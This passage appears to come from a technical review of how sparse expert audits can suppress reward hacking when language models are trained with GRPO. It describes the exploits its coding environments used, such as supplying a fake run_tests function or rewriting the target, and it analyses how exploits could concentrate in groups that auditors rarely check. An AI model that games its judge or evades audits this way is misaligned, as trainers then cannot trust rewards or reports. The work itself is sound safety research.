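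Gradient-norm clipping shortens the whole gradient to a set limit if it is longer than that, without changing its direction. Li and colleagues used a limit of 1.0 in both environments. Clipping never reverses a single update, but it can reverse the average update, because updates with an audited exploit are the most likely to exceed the limit and be shortened.

Under the earlier assumption, each exploit's gradient has a part shared by all exploits and a part specific to its wording, which is three times as long. If the shared part has length 0.01, 99 unaudited exploits push the policy toward exploiting by a total of 0.99, in steps too small to be clipped. The audited exploit's gradient has a shared part of −0.99 but a total length of 3.13. Clipping divides it by 3.13, which reduces the correction to −0.32 and leaves a net push of +0.67 toward exploiting. Clipping also shrinks everything else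 the policy would have learned from that batch by the same factor.

Most trainers then use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. It keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares. Each step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. A parameter with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with consistently large gradients.

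Suppose a parameter receives 99 gradients of +1, which push it toward the exploit, and then one of −99. Plain gradient ascent would return it to where it started. With Adam and the settings from Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs, the first 99 gradients move the parameter by 99 units, where a unit is the learning rate. The gradient of −99 changes the average gradient from +1 to −9, but it also raises the root of the average square from 1 to about 10. Adam divides the average by this root, so the next step is only −0.9 units, smaller than any one of the 99 steps it should undo. If later gradients are +1 again, the parameter moves back by about 7 units before it resumes its drift toward the exploit.

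The bias is largest for the first correction. At these settings, the large gradient stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients for hundreds of steps, so each later gradient of +1 moves the parameter by only about 0.1 units. If audits keep catching exploits at regular intervals, rewards and penalties shrink by similar factors and come closer to balancing, but by then the policy has taken 99 full-sized steps toward the exploit.

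Li and colleagues tried to measure Adam's effect on a first step, but the results were too noisy to compare audit designs. The effect of these operations in real training therefore remains unmeasured.

### Stability and bias

Trainers have good reasons for limiting large updates. Li and colleagues had to lower the learning rate in their LeetCode environment because pilot runs at a higher rate became unstable within 40 steps.

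Normalization also steadies training, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Dividing by the standard deviation evens out the size of updates across prompts, which lowers the variance of the gradient. They also show that random judge errors still only weaken the learning signal after normalization, as long as the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection add up to less than 1. Normalization is most harmful when a trainer combines it with rare, very large corrections.

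Mean squared error is a misleading standard for sparse audits. Statisticians often use it when they accept some bias in exchange for less noise, because it counts both. At a 1% audit rate, the unbiased reward of an exploit has a mean squared error of 99. A floor of −5 reduces the error to 1.24, but the exploit then receives an average reward of +0.94. Ignoring the audits and always giving +1 lowers the error further, to 1, even though it removes the correction altogether.

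Nomand and colleagues' results show the same danger. They compared ways of estimating a gradient from a subset of responses, chosen partly for how informative they seemed likely to be. Without reweighting, the estimate had about a third of the mean squared error of their unbiased method (0.050 against 0.145) but twelve times the bias. In training, leaving out the reweighting lowered average accuracy from 49.2% to 47.1%. The evidence is mixed, though, because in another comparison in the same paper the error without reweighting was 0.218, higher than that of the unbiased method.

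Evidence from audits also suggests that normalization can weaken the correction. When Li and colleagues normalized their reweighted rewards in Countdown-Code, the exploit rate at the end of training was 19%, compared with 0.8% without normalization, though they ran the normalized version only once.

A trainer can keep the safety limits and avoid most of the bias if corrections rarely reach those limits. For a reward floor of −5, this requires an audit rate of at least 1/6, or about 17%. Applying that rate to every response would take many expert audits, but the trainer can reserve it for responses where a mistake would do the most damage and accept large multipliers for the rest.

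## Which outputs to audit and how hard to penalize an exploit

Under the random correction, every accepted response has the same chance of an audit, and the trainer sets the penalty so that an exploit's average reward equals its expert label. Li and colleagues instead choose separately which accepted responses to audit and what reward, c, a caught exploit should receive.

As long as the trainer divides each response's correction by its audit probability, auditing some responses more often than others changes only the noise in a centered update. Li and colleagues' main design skips the division and gives every caught exploit the same fixed reward, so the choice of responses to audit also affects the direction of the average update.

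### The reward for a caught exploit

In Li and colleagues' LeetCode environment, a response that passes the judge earns a = 3.5, and a well-formed response that fails earns b = 0.5. Since the expert marks an exploit as failed, the obvious reward for a caught exploit is 0.5.

Take a group of 16 responses with four exploits and twelve failures, and suppose the expert checks all four exploits. These are the advantages for several values of c, with normalization by the sample standard deviation:

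| Reward for caught exploits | Exploits, centered | Failures, centered | Exploits, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +2.25 | −0.75 | +1.68 |
| 2 | +1.13 | −0.38 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 (b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −2.25 | +0.75 | −1.68 |
| −11.5 | −9 | +3 | −1.68 |

With c = 0.5, all sixteen responses earn the same reward, so the group produces no update even though the expert caught every exploit. Exploits in unaudited groups are still reinforced. If experts audited a random third of groups like this one, the average push toward exploits would be two thirds of its original strength.

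The reflected penalty, 2b − a, is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. It turns every reward r in this group into 2b − r, so each response's difference from the mean changes sign but not size. Li and colleagues prove that this is the only fixed reward that exactly reverses the push both with and without normalization.

Normalization makes the exact size of the penalty irrelevant in this group. Cutting an exploit's reward from 3.5 to 2 leaves its normalized advantage unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the reward's distance from the group mean. Any reward below 0.5 gives the exploit an equally large negative advantage.

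The reversed groups still have to outweigh the unaudited ones. If experts check every output in a random fraction p of such groups, the reflected penalty leaves an average push of 1 − 2p times the original. Auditing a third of the groups therefore leaves a third of the push toward exploits, and removing it entirely requires auditing half. With centered advantages, a harsher penalty lowers that threshold. A penalty of −11.5 makes the reversed push four times as strong as the original, so auditing 20% of the groups is enough to cancel the original push. With normalized advantages, the threshold stays at one half.

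### What the reflected penalty gives up

The picture changes when a group also contains correct responses. Suppose it has four exploits, four correct responses and eight failures, and the expert checks all eight accepted responses. The centered advantages are:

| Reward for caught exploits | Exploits | Correct | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 (b) | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
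| −0.5 (adaptive) | −1.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Here the plain failure reward already pushes the policy away from exploits, because the correct responses raise the group mean. The reflected penalty pushes twice as hard as needed to reverse the original advantage. Li and colleagues derive an adaptive version, 2μ − a, where μ is the mean reward of the non-exploit responses. In this group μ is 1.5, so a caught exploit earns −0.5 and its advantage goes from +1.5 to exactly −1.5. The trainer can calculate μ only after the expert has checked every accepted response in the group.

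The cost of the reflected penalty is that the reward no longer estimates the expert label. If experts checked everything and caught exploits earned 0.5, the average reward would be 0.5 plus three times the probability of a correct response. With the reflected penalty, it is

0.5 + 3 × (probability correct − probability exploit)

Training then treats an exploit as worse than an open failure, although the expert calls both wrong. That is reasonable when a program tampers with its tests, but less so when an honest program has a bug that a partial test suite misses. Suppose the policy can either make an honest attempt, which always passes the tests and is correct with probability u, or give up and earn 0.5. If caught errors earn 0.5, attempting is better at any u above zero. With the reflected penalty it is better only when u is above one half, and with a reward of −11.5 only when u is above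 80%. A harsh penalty can therefore discourage honest attempts as well as exploits. Under the reflected penalty, a correct response that the expert wrongly rejects also loses 6 points instead of 3.

Another limitation is that the first group's reversed advantages favor the twelve failures, so the update moves probability from one kind of wrong response to another. Moya and colleagues set a stricter goal, selective control, which requires making exploits less likely without making correct responses less likely. They define it using the probability of exploits rather than their share of accepted responses, because that share can fall while exploits become more common. A group with no correct responses does nothing directly to keep correct responses from becoming less likely.

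When only some outputs are audited and the penalty is fixed, the average reward misses even the stricter target. An exploit with a one-in-three chance of being audited earns 3.5 − 6/3 = 1.5 on average, more than an ordinary failure. Dividing the penalty by the audit probability would lower the average to −2.5, but a caught exploit would then earn −14.5. Li and colleagues accept the bias to keep corrections smaller, and compensate by choosing carefully where to audit.

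### What one expert label is worth

As the comparison of hard and easy problems showed, an uncaught exploit gains most when few other responses in its group pass. If k of the K responses in a group pass and the others all earn b, the normalized advantage of each passing response is

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk) )

To compare groups, Li and colleagues add up the exploits' advantages in each group and divide by K, the same measure of the push used earlier for the group of eight. The value of a label is the amount by which a full audit of the group lowers this push, divided by the k labels that the audit takes. For groups of 16 in which every passing response is an exploit, the reflected penalty gives:

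| Passing responses | Advantage of each exploit | Push of the whole group | Value per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.234 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.419 | 0.210 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.419 | 0.070 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group with eight exploits pushes the policy about twice as hard as a group with one, but auditing it takes eight times as many labels. With 16 labels, an expert could reverse 16 one-exploit groups and lower the total push by 7.5. Using the same labels on two eight-exploit groups would lower the total push by 1.9, and using them on one group of 16 would change nothing.

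In practice many passing responses are correct, and auditing those doesn't reduce how strongly training reinforces exploits. If the passing responses in a k-pass group are all exploits with probability e and all correct otherwise, the value in the table is multiplied by e. Hard problems tend to produce groups with few passes, and the policy can often pass these problems only by exploiting the judge. If so, e is higher in low-pass groups, which strengthens the case for auditing them.

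The benefit of auditing low-pass groups is smaller when advantages are only centered and groups mix exploits with correct responses. If each passing response independently has a one-half chance of being an exploit, a label in a one-pass group is worth 1.3 times as much as a label in an eight-pass group, compared with 3.9 times in the table above.

### Auditing low-pass groups first

Li and colleagues turn this into a rule called low-pass budgeted audits. The trainer sets the audit budget as a fraction of all accepted responses, or passes, in the batch. It then sorts the groups by number of passes, and experts check whole groups starting with the fewest. Suppose six groups have 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 15 passes, for a total of 42, and the budget is one third of that, or 14 labels. Experts check the first three groups, which takes 7 labels. The next group needs 8 labels and only 7 remain, so the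 trainer audits it with probability 7/8. The last two groups get no audit.

By the rule's optimality theorem, auditing low-pass groups first gives the lowest expected push toward exploits if the value per label is never negative and never rises with the pass count. The theorem covers designs that audit whole groups, choose them using only pass counts and independent random draws, give every caught exploit the same reward, and stay within the same expected budget. It also assumes that a group's mix of exploits and correct responses depends only on its pass count, apart from chance unrelated to the audit draw.

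The proof treats allocating the budget as a fractional knapsack problem. Each label used on a k-pass group lowers the expected push by a known amount, so the best plan uses the most valuable labels first. If each value is only within γ of a sequence that never rises, the rule's result differs from the best by at most 2γ times the budget. The theorem also covers audits of part of a group if advantages are centered and any of the group's passing responses are equally likely to be its exploits. It does not cover them when advantages are normalized, because partial audits can then achieve a lower push.

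Li and colleagues tested the main condition on policy snapshots from two coding environments, each with about 1,000 prompts. The rule was the best of the designs that the theorem covers in 123 of 144 comparisons, and it was within 0.0004 of the best in the other 21.

The theorem concerns the push at one moment, for a policy that doesn't change. It guarantees the best use of a budget but not that the budget is large enough. The next table shows three hypothetical batches of sixteen groups, with normalized advantages, the reflected penalty and a budget of one third. All responses not mentioned are failures, and the figures are the total push on exploits:

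| Batch | No audits | Random third of groups | Fewest passes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 groups with 4 exploits, 8 groups with 12 correct | +3.35 | +1.12 | −3.35 |
| 4 groups with 4 exploits, 12 groups with 12 exploits | +6.71 | +2.24 | +0.75 |
| 16 groups with 12 exploits | +6.71 | +2.24 | +2.24 |

In the first batch, all the exploits are in low-pass groups, and the budget is enough to reverse every one. In the second, it is still best to start with low-pass groups, but most of the push comes from groups the budget is too small to cover. In the third, every group has the same number of passes, so the ordering makes no difference.

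The ordering is wrong if exploits are concentrated enough in high-pass groups. When all the passing responses in a group are exploits, a label is worth three times as much in a four-pass group as in a twelve-pass group. But if this is true of 25% of four-pass groups and 90% of twelve-pass groups, a label is worth 0.052 on average in a four-pass group and 0.063 in a twelve-pass group, so experts should check the twelve-pass groups first.

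In the LeetCode runs where caught exploits earned only the failure reward, the proportion of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80% as exploits spread. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more exploits than eight random groups. The choices of penalty and of which groups to audit therefore depend on each other, because a penalty that only takes away a caught exploit's reward gives exploits time to spread to groups that experts don't check.

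### Rules with other aims

Li and colleagues report that Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman, in their October 2026 blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, prefer to audit groups with *more* passes. Sakib and colleagues study a fixed collection of attempts by coding agents, without training a policy, and want to estimate accurately what a full audit would show. Their corrections divide by the audit probability, so only the variance of the estimate is left to reduce.

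Only accepted responses can be corrected, so a group with many of them can contribute more noise. Under the expert label, each exploit in the LeetCode example adds 9 × (1 − q)/q to the variance of the rewards, where q is the group's audit probability. Twelve exploits add three times as much variance as four, but auditing them also takes three times as many labels, so at equal q an additional label reduces this variance by the same amount in either group.

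With normalized advantages, reducing variance can even favor auditing groups with few passes. In a group of 16 with only exploits and failures, a full audit with the reflected penalty changes each advantage by twice its size. The squares of these changes add up to 60 however many exploits there are, but removing that noise takes fewer labels when fewer responses pass. Total variance is therefore lowest when the audit probability q is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of passes, so a four-pass group gets 1.7 times the audit probability of a twelve-pass group. The audit probabilities that Li and colleagues chose to reduce the variance of Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's advantage correction also fell as the number of passes rose. Whether minimizing variance favors high-pass groups thus depends on which quantity the trainer is estimating and how the audits are priced.

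*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, using a majority vote instead of a judge to train on mathematics and logic questions whose true answers are expensive to obtain. The policy answers each question eight times, and its most common answer serves as a pseudo-label. When the majority is wrong, training reinforces the error and makes the next vote worse. One true answer is enough to score the whole group of eight responses, so a label costs the same for every group.

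They measure a label's value by the corrective advantage gap, the Euclidean distance between the group's advantages under the true answer and under the pseudo-label. Suppose five of the eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are all correct, the true label reverses every advantage, and the gap is 5.66, the largest possible. If only one is correct, the gap is 4.88. If none is, the true label reduces all advantages to zero, and the gap is 2.83. In that case, the label stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer but doesn't reinforce a correct one. The failure reward b has the same effect in a group without correct responses.

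Wang and colleagues also prove that a large gap limits how closely the update from the pseudo-label can agree with the true one. If the eight responses' gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the two updates is exactly 1 − gap²/16, which gives −0.49 for a gap of 4.88. The limit is looser for gradients that overlap or differ in length. If the largest eigenvalue of their similarity matrix is ten times the smallest, the same gap allows a cosine of up to 0.55, so the two updates could still point in broadly the same direction.

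The gap depends on the true answer, which the trainer doesn't have before requesting it. The CARE method therefore trains two small classifiers on the labels obtained so far, using the policy's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their lengths. The first estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. The trainer keeps the majority answers with the highest estimates as pseudo-labels and reduces their advantages in proportion to the estimated chance that they are wrong. For the other questions, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority responses are correct, which determines the expected gap. The trainer requests true answers for the questions with the largest expected gaps and drops the rest from the update.

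CARE aims for accuracy in general, and the gap counts any difference between the two sets of advantages, whether or not it rewards an exploit. In groups with only exploits and failures, replacing the judge's normalized advantages with their reflections gives the same gap for one exploit as for eight, so the measure alone would not favor low-pass groups. Low-pass groups become attractive to audit when each accepted response needs its own label, as with programs that an expert must check one by one. Dropping uncertain questions is a separate remedy that needs no expert labels. It stops an unreliable reward from doing harm, but it cannot push the policy away from an exploit.

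### Exploits where audits are unlikely

When experts audit low-pass groups first, some accepted responses have no chance of being audited, and the policy influences which ones. An exploit that works only occasionally appears in low-pass groups, where experts find it, but one that works on nearly every attempt produces groups in which almost everything passes, and these are audited last. Training penalizes exploits in the audited groups and rewards them in the others, so over time the surviving exploits may be those that experts rarely see, even without any planning by the policy. A policy could also learn to exploit only the kinds of problem on which most of its responses pass, since it can often recognize them from the prompt.

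Two features of GRPO weaken this selection. First, the reward for hiding an exploit is small. Its normalized advantage is 0.56 when twelve responses in the group pass, 0.25 when fifteen pass, and zero when all of them pass. Second, where most of the other passing responses are correct, an exploit gains nothing relative to them. The selection still weakly favors exploits, though, and when a whole group passes, nothing moves the policy back. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps, too few to show whether a policy drifts into such groups over a long run.

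Any general guarantee against exploits requires closing this gap in coverage, and a minimum audit rate for every accepted response closes it. Suppose the groups that would otherwise go unaudited in a step contain 100 accepted responses, 60 of them exploits. A 5% minimum uses five labels per step and finds three exploits on average. The trainer would soon notice that the low-pass groups no longer contain most of the exploits, and could change the audit order or raise the budget.

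At that rate, exploits are easier to find than to suppress. With a fixed reflected penalty, fully auditing 5% of the high-pass groups leaves 90% of the push toward exploits. To reverse that push on average, the trainer has to divide the correction by 0.05, which makes corrections large and rare again.

Corrections for caught exploits are less extreme in groups where many responses pass, if the trainer applies them to the normalized advantages. An exploit that is one of twelve passing responses has an advantage of +0.56, and fully reversing it subtracts 1.12. At a 5% audit rate, the corrected advantage of a caught exploit is 0.56 − 1.12/0.05 = −21.8. If the exploit is the only passing response in its group, the same audit rate gives 3.75 − 7.5/0.05 = −146. Low audit rates therefore do the least damage where many responses pass. Li and colleagues used this pattern in the variance-based version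 of the advantage correction, lowering the audit probability as the number of passes rose, but never below 10%.

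## Training experiments with sparse audits

Two research groups have trained language models while an expert checked only some of the accepted responses, and both found designs that stopped an exploit. In both cases, the exploit was already common when the audits began, and the expert was a program that gave exact verdicts at almost no cost. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about reversing a widespread exploit than about catching a new one.

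### A digit puzzle with one exploit

Moya and colleagues tested audits on their digit-replacement task, which replaces each digit with a pair of digits. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The judge checks only the last two digits, so a policy can exploit it by copying the partly wrong hint in the prompt.

The policy was Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers with a wrong ending (40%). After this fine-tuning, 30.5% of its responses to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were exploits. Each training run had 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt, or 320 responses in total. They ran every method with five random seeds.

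Their method, projected audit correction, adds a second movement to each GRPO step:

1. From the judge's verdicts on all 16 responses, the trainer estimates the direction in which the acceptance rate rises fastest.
2. The expert audits each accepted response with probability ρ. An audited exploit counts as 1/ρ exploits, and every other response counts as zero. From these values, the trainer estimates the direction in which the exploit rate rises fastest.
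3. The trainer removes any part of the exploit direction that lies along the acceptance direction.
4. After the ordinary GRPO step, the trainer moves the parameters against what is left of the exploit direction.

Suppose there are only two parameters, with an acceptance direction of (2, 0) and an exploit direction of (1.5, 1). Removing the part of the exploit direction that lies along the acceptance direction leaves (0, 1), so the correction lowers only the second parameter. Without this projection, the correction would also lower the first parameter and undo some of the gain in acceptance. Every accepted response in this task is either correct or an exploit, so if the correction lowers the exploit rate without changing the acceptance rate, it must raise the share of correct responses.

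These are the results on test prompts, averaged over the five seeds:

| Method | Audit rate | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
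| Correction without projection | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for a full audit, and worked almost as well. The dip at the 50% audit rate is probably due to chance, since results at that rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across seeds. The projection made learning faster but did not improve the final results. With full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the version without it later caught up.

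Several features make this setting easy. All the exploits involve copying the hint, so a penalty on one should carry over to the rest. The policy already solves 30% of the puzzles, so training has correct solutions to reinforce. Exploits are also so common that even at a 25% audit rate, the expert has about an 81% chance of catching at least one in the first round. At a 1% audit rate, the expert would catch about one exploit in the entire run if the policy kept exploiting at its starting rate.

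The method also avoids the large, rare corrections that make sparse audits difficult. Moya and colleagues give the correction the same length as the GRPO step, or a fixed minimum length if the step is shorter. This rescaling cancels the extra length that dividing by ρ gives the exploit direction, so the same set of caught exploits moves the policy equally far at every audit rate. The experiment shows that a quarter of the labels can give a good enough direction, but it doesn't test how rewards like −99 affect training.

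### Two coding environments

Li and colleagues ran experiments closer to ordinary training. They used two environments, with 256 responses per step in each.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduced the first environment, which uses programming problems from the website LeetCode. The grader runs a function called run_tests, and a response can supply its own version that passes no matter what the program does. When Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without safeguards, it learned this exploit in all ten runs. Li and colleagues use each problem's real test suite as the expert in their experiments.

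In the second environment, Countdown-Code, the policy (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes a solution file, which repeats the target, and a test file. The usual exploit is to change the target in the solution file to whatever the expression equals. The expert is a program that checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

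Li and colleagues first trained each policy without audits until about a quarter of its responses were exploits (24.2% in LeetCode and 25.4% in Countdown-Code). They then trained it for 40 more steps under different audit designs. The runs in a comparison used the same prompts in the same order. They preregistered the designs, main measure and decision rule for every comparison, which makes it harder to choose a favorable measure afterward, but many of the comparisons have only one seed.

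The audit budget was a third of the accepted responses in LeetCode. Except in the last row of the next table, a caught exploit earned the reflected penalty of −2.5. The table gives exploit rates over the last ten steps:

| Audits in LeetCode | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | | |
| Random single responses | 45.6% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Random whole groups | 36.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
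| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Every accepted response | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Every accepted response, caught exploits earn the failure reward | 21.1% | 1.4% | 8.4% |

Random audits barely helped, even though they caught hundreds of exploits. This fits the earlier calculation, in which auditing a random third of the groups leaves a third of the push toward exploits. Auditing low-pass groups first removed the exploit within about ten steps. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the labels from this method caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. This difference is modest, so much of the benefit probably came from the larger advantages that exploits receive in low-pass groups.

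Low-pass-first audits also used about half as many labels, because the budget is a share of accepted responses and fewer responses were accepted once the exploits were gone. The three runs used between 1,314 and 1,385 labels each, or about 13% of the responses the policy generated.

Countdown-Code gave the same ranking in one seed, with a final exploit rate of 0.1% for low-pass-first audits and 50.1% for audits of random groups. The policy trained with low-pass-first audits was also 5.3 percentage points more accurate on held-out problems. In LeetCode, held-out accuracy was about the same for both, even though the policy with random audits kept exploiting the judge. LeetCode is therefore a poor test of whether an audit design harms accuracy.

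Projected audit correction did badly in Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues applied Moya and colleagues' original rule, the policy collapsed after one step, probably in part because they were training all of the model's parameters rather than a small adapter. They then changed the projection to account for the Adam optimizer's rescaling of each parameter. At a 28% audit rate, the exploit rate still rose to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. Li and colleagues point out that the judge's reward still reinforces exploits under this method, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that reward. Because they adapted the method and ran each version once, the result doesn't contradict the digit experiment, but it shows that success on the puzzle may not carry over.

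### Penalty size

The usual target of an audit correction treats an exploit like any other failure. In the bottom row of the LeetCode table, this target left between 1.4% and 21.1% of responses as exploits after 40 steps, even though the expert missed nothing. As shown earlier, groups that contain only exploits and failures produce no update with this target.

The penalty mattered even more when audits were limited. Li and colleagues tested designs in which the expert checked eight groups per step:

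| Groups audited in LeetCode | Reward for caught exploits | Final exploit rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at random | 0.5 (failure) | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| Eight with the fewest passes | 0.5 (failure) | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight with the fewest passes | −2.5 (reflected) | 0.04% | 1,779 |

Choosing the groups carefully made no difference until caught exploits earned less than ordinary failures. The size of the penalty seems less important. In one LeetCode run with low-pass-first audits, a reward of −0.25 for caught exploits also suppressed exploits. This fits the earlier result that normalization makes the exact penalty irrelevant in groups that contain only exploits and failures.

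### The budget threshold

With the reflected penalty, low-pass-first audits worked when the budget was 20% of accepted responses and failed when it was 10%. But other designs succeeded with a 10% budget:

| Design in LeetCode | Budget | Final exploit rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass-first | 33% | 0.0–0.2% (three seeds) | 1,314–1,385 |
| Low-pass-first | 20% | 0.1% and 0.3% | about 840 |
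| Low-pass-first | 10% | 40.2% and 45.0% | 801 in the first seed |
| Low-pass-first, effect of audits multiplied by 3.1 | 10% | 0.04% | 456 |
| Unbiased advantage correction | 10% | 0.8% | 540 |

The 20% and 10% budgets used nearly the same number of labels in total. With the 10% budget, the exploits persisted, so the policy kept producing accepted responses that used up labels. With the 20% budget, the expert checked twice as large a share from the start, which was enough to reverse the trend, and label use then fell. The outcome depended on how many labels the expert supplied early on rather than over the whole run.

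The fourth row shows that a 10% audit budget was too small only because each audit had too weak an effect. Li and colleagues multiplied the audits' changes to the normalized advantages by 3.1, the factor that, on a fixed set of prompts, made their total effect match that of a full audit. This suppressed the exploit with expert labels for only 4.5% of all responses, the lowest share in any of their successful runs. They ran this design and the unbiased correction with a 10% budget once each.

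Increasing the penalty before normalization was less effective. With a 10% budget and a reward of −11.5 for caught exploits, the exploit rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, and the run would have looked successful if it had stopped at step 20. But the rate rose to 10.2% in the last five steps, and when Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimizer, it reached 44.9% within another ten steps.

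### Unbiased corrections and accuracy

Low-pass-first audits give a biased update because they leave out the high-pass groups and don't reweight the others to compensate. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared these audits with two corrections that give unbiased gradient estimates. They ran each method with three seeds and the same expected audit budget of 28% of accepted responses.

With the reward correction, the expert audits each accepted response independently, a caught exploit receives a reward of −5.94, and the trainer centers the advantages without normalizing them. The advantage correction uses Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's method, and the expert audits whole groups chosen at random.

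Both corrections suppressed the exploit. Its final rate was below 1% in every run with the reward correction and between 0.35% and 2.19% with the advantage correction. But both corrections used the reflected penalty as their target. In the one run where Li and colleagues used the failure reward as the target of the reward correction instead, the final exploit rate was 14.7%. The results therefore support using unbiased estimates of a penalty harsher than the expert label, but are less encouraging about the standard correction.

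The policies trained with unbiased corrections solved fewer problems honestly. Li and colleagues tested each final policy on 1,000 held-out problems, with eight responses per problem. These are the differences in accuracy from low-pass-first audits, in percentage points:

| Design in Countdown-Code | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased reward correction | −6.1 | −11.8 | −7.3 |
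| Unbiased advantage correction | −8.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |
| Full audit | +2.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

The differences are large, since the low-pass-first policies solved about 52% of the problems in the second and third seeds.

The advantage correction was less accurate than low-pass-first audits, and answers cut off at the length limit explain little of the gap. In one seed, 23.4% of the correction's answers were unreadable, almost all because they were cut off, and the correction was more accurate than low-pass-first audits among readable answers. But when Li and colleagues let the policy finish its cut-off answers, only 7 of 1,863 were correct, and the gap stayed at 7.9 points. In the other two seeds, few answers were cut off and the gap was at least 10 points.

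The lack of normalization does not explain the loss with the reward correction either. Low-pass-first audits were more accurate without normalization than with it, and without it they beat the reward correction by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds tested on held-out problems.

### Noise and bias

Comparing the advantage correction with the full audit shows whether its loss of accuracy came from bias or noise. For any given batch, the correction has exactly the same expected update as the full audit. If that update were harmful, the full audit would have lost accuracy too, but its accuracy was within about two points of low-pass-first audits in every seed. The loss must therefore come from the noise introduced by choosing groups to audit at random and by the large corrections that result.

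Low-pass-first audits, by contrast, are biased, meaning that their expected update differs from that of a full audit. They add little randomness because they choose groups mostly by pass count. In this environment, the bias did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the design used 28% as many labels as the full audit.

The reward correction was already noisy at this audit rate. The random draw gives an exploit's reward a standard deviation of 3.2, while the judge's rewards range only from 0 to 1.2. Once exploits become rare, corrections do too, so the policies probably lost much of their accuracy early and didn't recover it within 40 steps. Li and colleagues did not establish which part of the randomness caused the loss.

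They also tested a less noisy version of the advantage correction. It kept the same expected budget and the same expected update on a given batch, but audited groups with more passes less often, with a minimum probability of 10%. In the first seed, it was 6.8 points more accurate than the uniform correction and 1.2 points less accurate than low-pass-first audits, though the 1.2-point difference could be chance. Unbiased corrections can therefore preserve accuracy if the trainer allocates the audits well.

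This result comes from a single run, and the 1,498 labels it used don't include those used to set the probabilities. Li and colleagues calculated the probabilities from 1,000 groups in which the expert had checked all 5,250 accepted responses. A trainer with an expensive expert would need a way to choose them with fewer labels, such as using the pass counts alone.

Noise did no clear harm in LeetCode. With the advantage correction, final exploit rates were 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2%, and held-out accuracy was similar to that with low-pass-first audits. But accuracy in LeetCode hardly changed even when the exploit spread, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that noise was harmless.

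### Predicting a run from its starting point

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which designs would work. Before each run, they could sample the starting policy's responses to about 1,000 prompts and calculate the design's average push toward exploits. They predicted a final exploit rate below 2% if the push was negative and 10% or more if it was positive.

This rule correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs. Sixteen of the 39 predictions were preregistered, and 13 of those were correct. The preregistered predictions covered failures as well as successes, including the change from a 10% to a 20% budget. The three incorrect predictions were close. Two runs with predicted suppression ended at 2.2% and 3.4%, and one with a predicted failure ended at 7.9%. The exploit was already returning in that last run, which used the harsh penalty.

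The other three misses were among four runs with random audits of 40% of accepted responses and a reward of −11.5 for caught exploits. When the expert audited whole groups, the calculated push was only just negative (−0.002), and neither run suppressed the exploit. When the expert audited single responses, the push was stronger (−0.067), but one of the two runs still ended with a 13.7% exploit rate.

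The strength of a design's push against exploits did not reliably predict how well it would work. In one pilot, the rule mentioned earlier that audited only parts of groups pushed harder against exploits than low-pass-first audits did, but it ended with a higher exploit rate (47.8% compared with 31.3%). The pilot started 40 steps later than the main runs, and from that point even low-pass-first audits failed with the 20% budget that had worked from the earlier start. The cause is uncertain because there was only one pilot, but the result suggests that the budget needed depends on when the audits begin.

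A prediction from the starting policy also misses changes during training. Before continuing the run with the harsh penalty, Li and colleagues recalculated the push and predicted that the exploit rate would end below 10%, but it rose to 40.5%. They have not compared the rule with a simpler one, such as predicting success for every low-pass-first design with a large enough budget. The calculation also requires knowing which sampled responses are exploits, so it would be expensive if people had to label them.

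### Other tests of partial or imperfect labels

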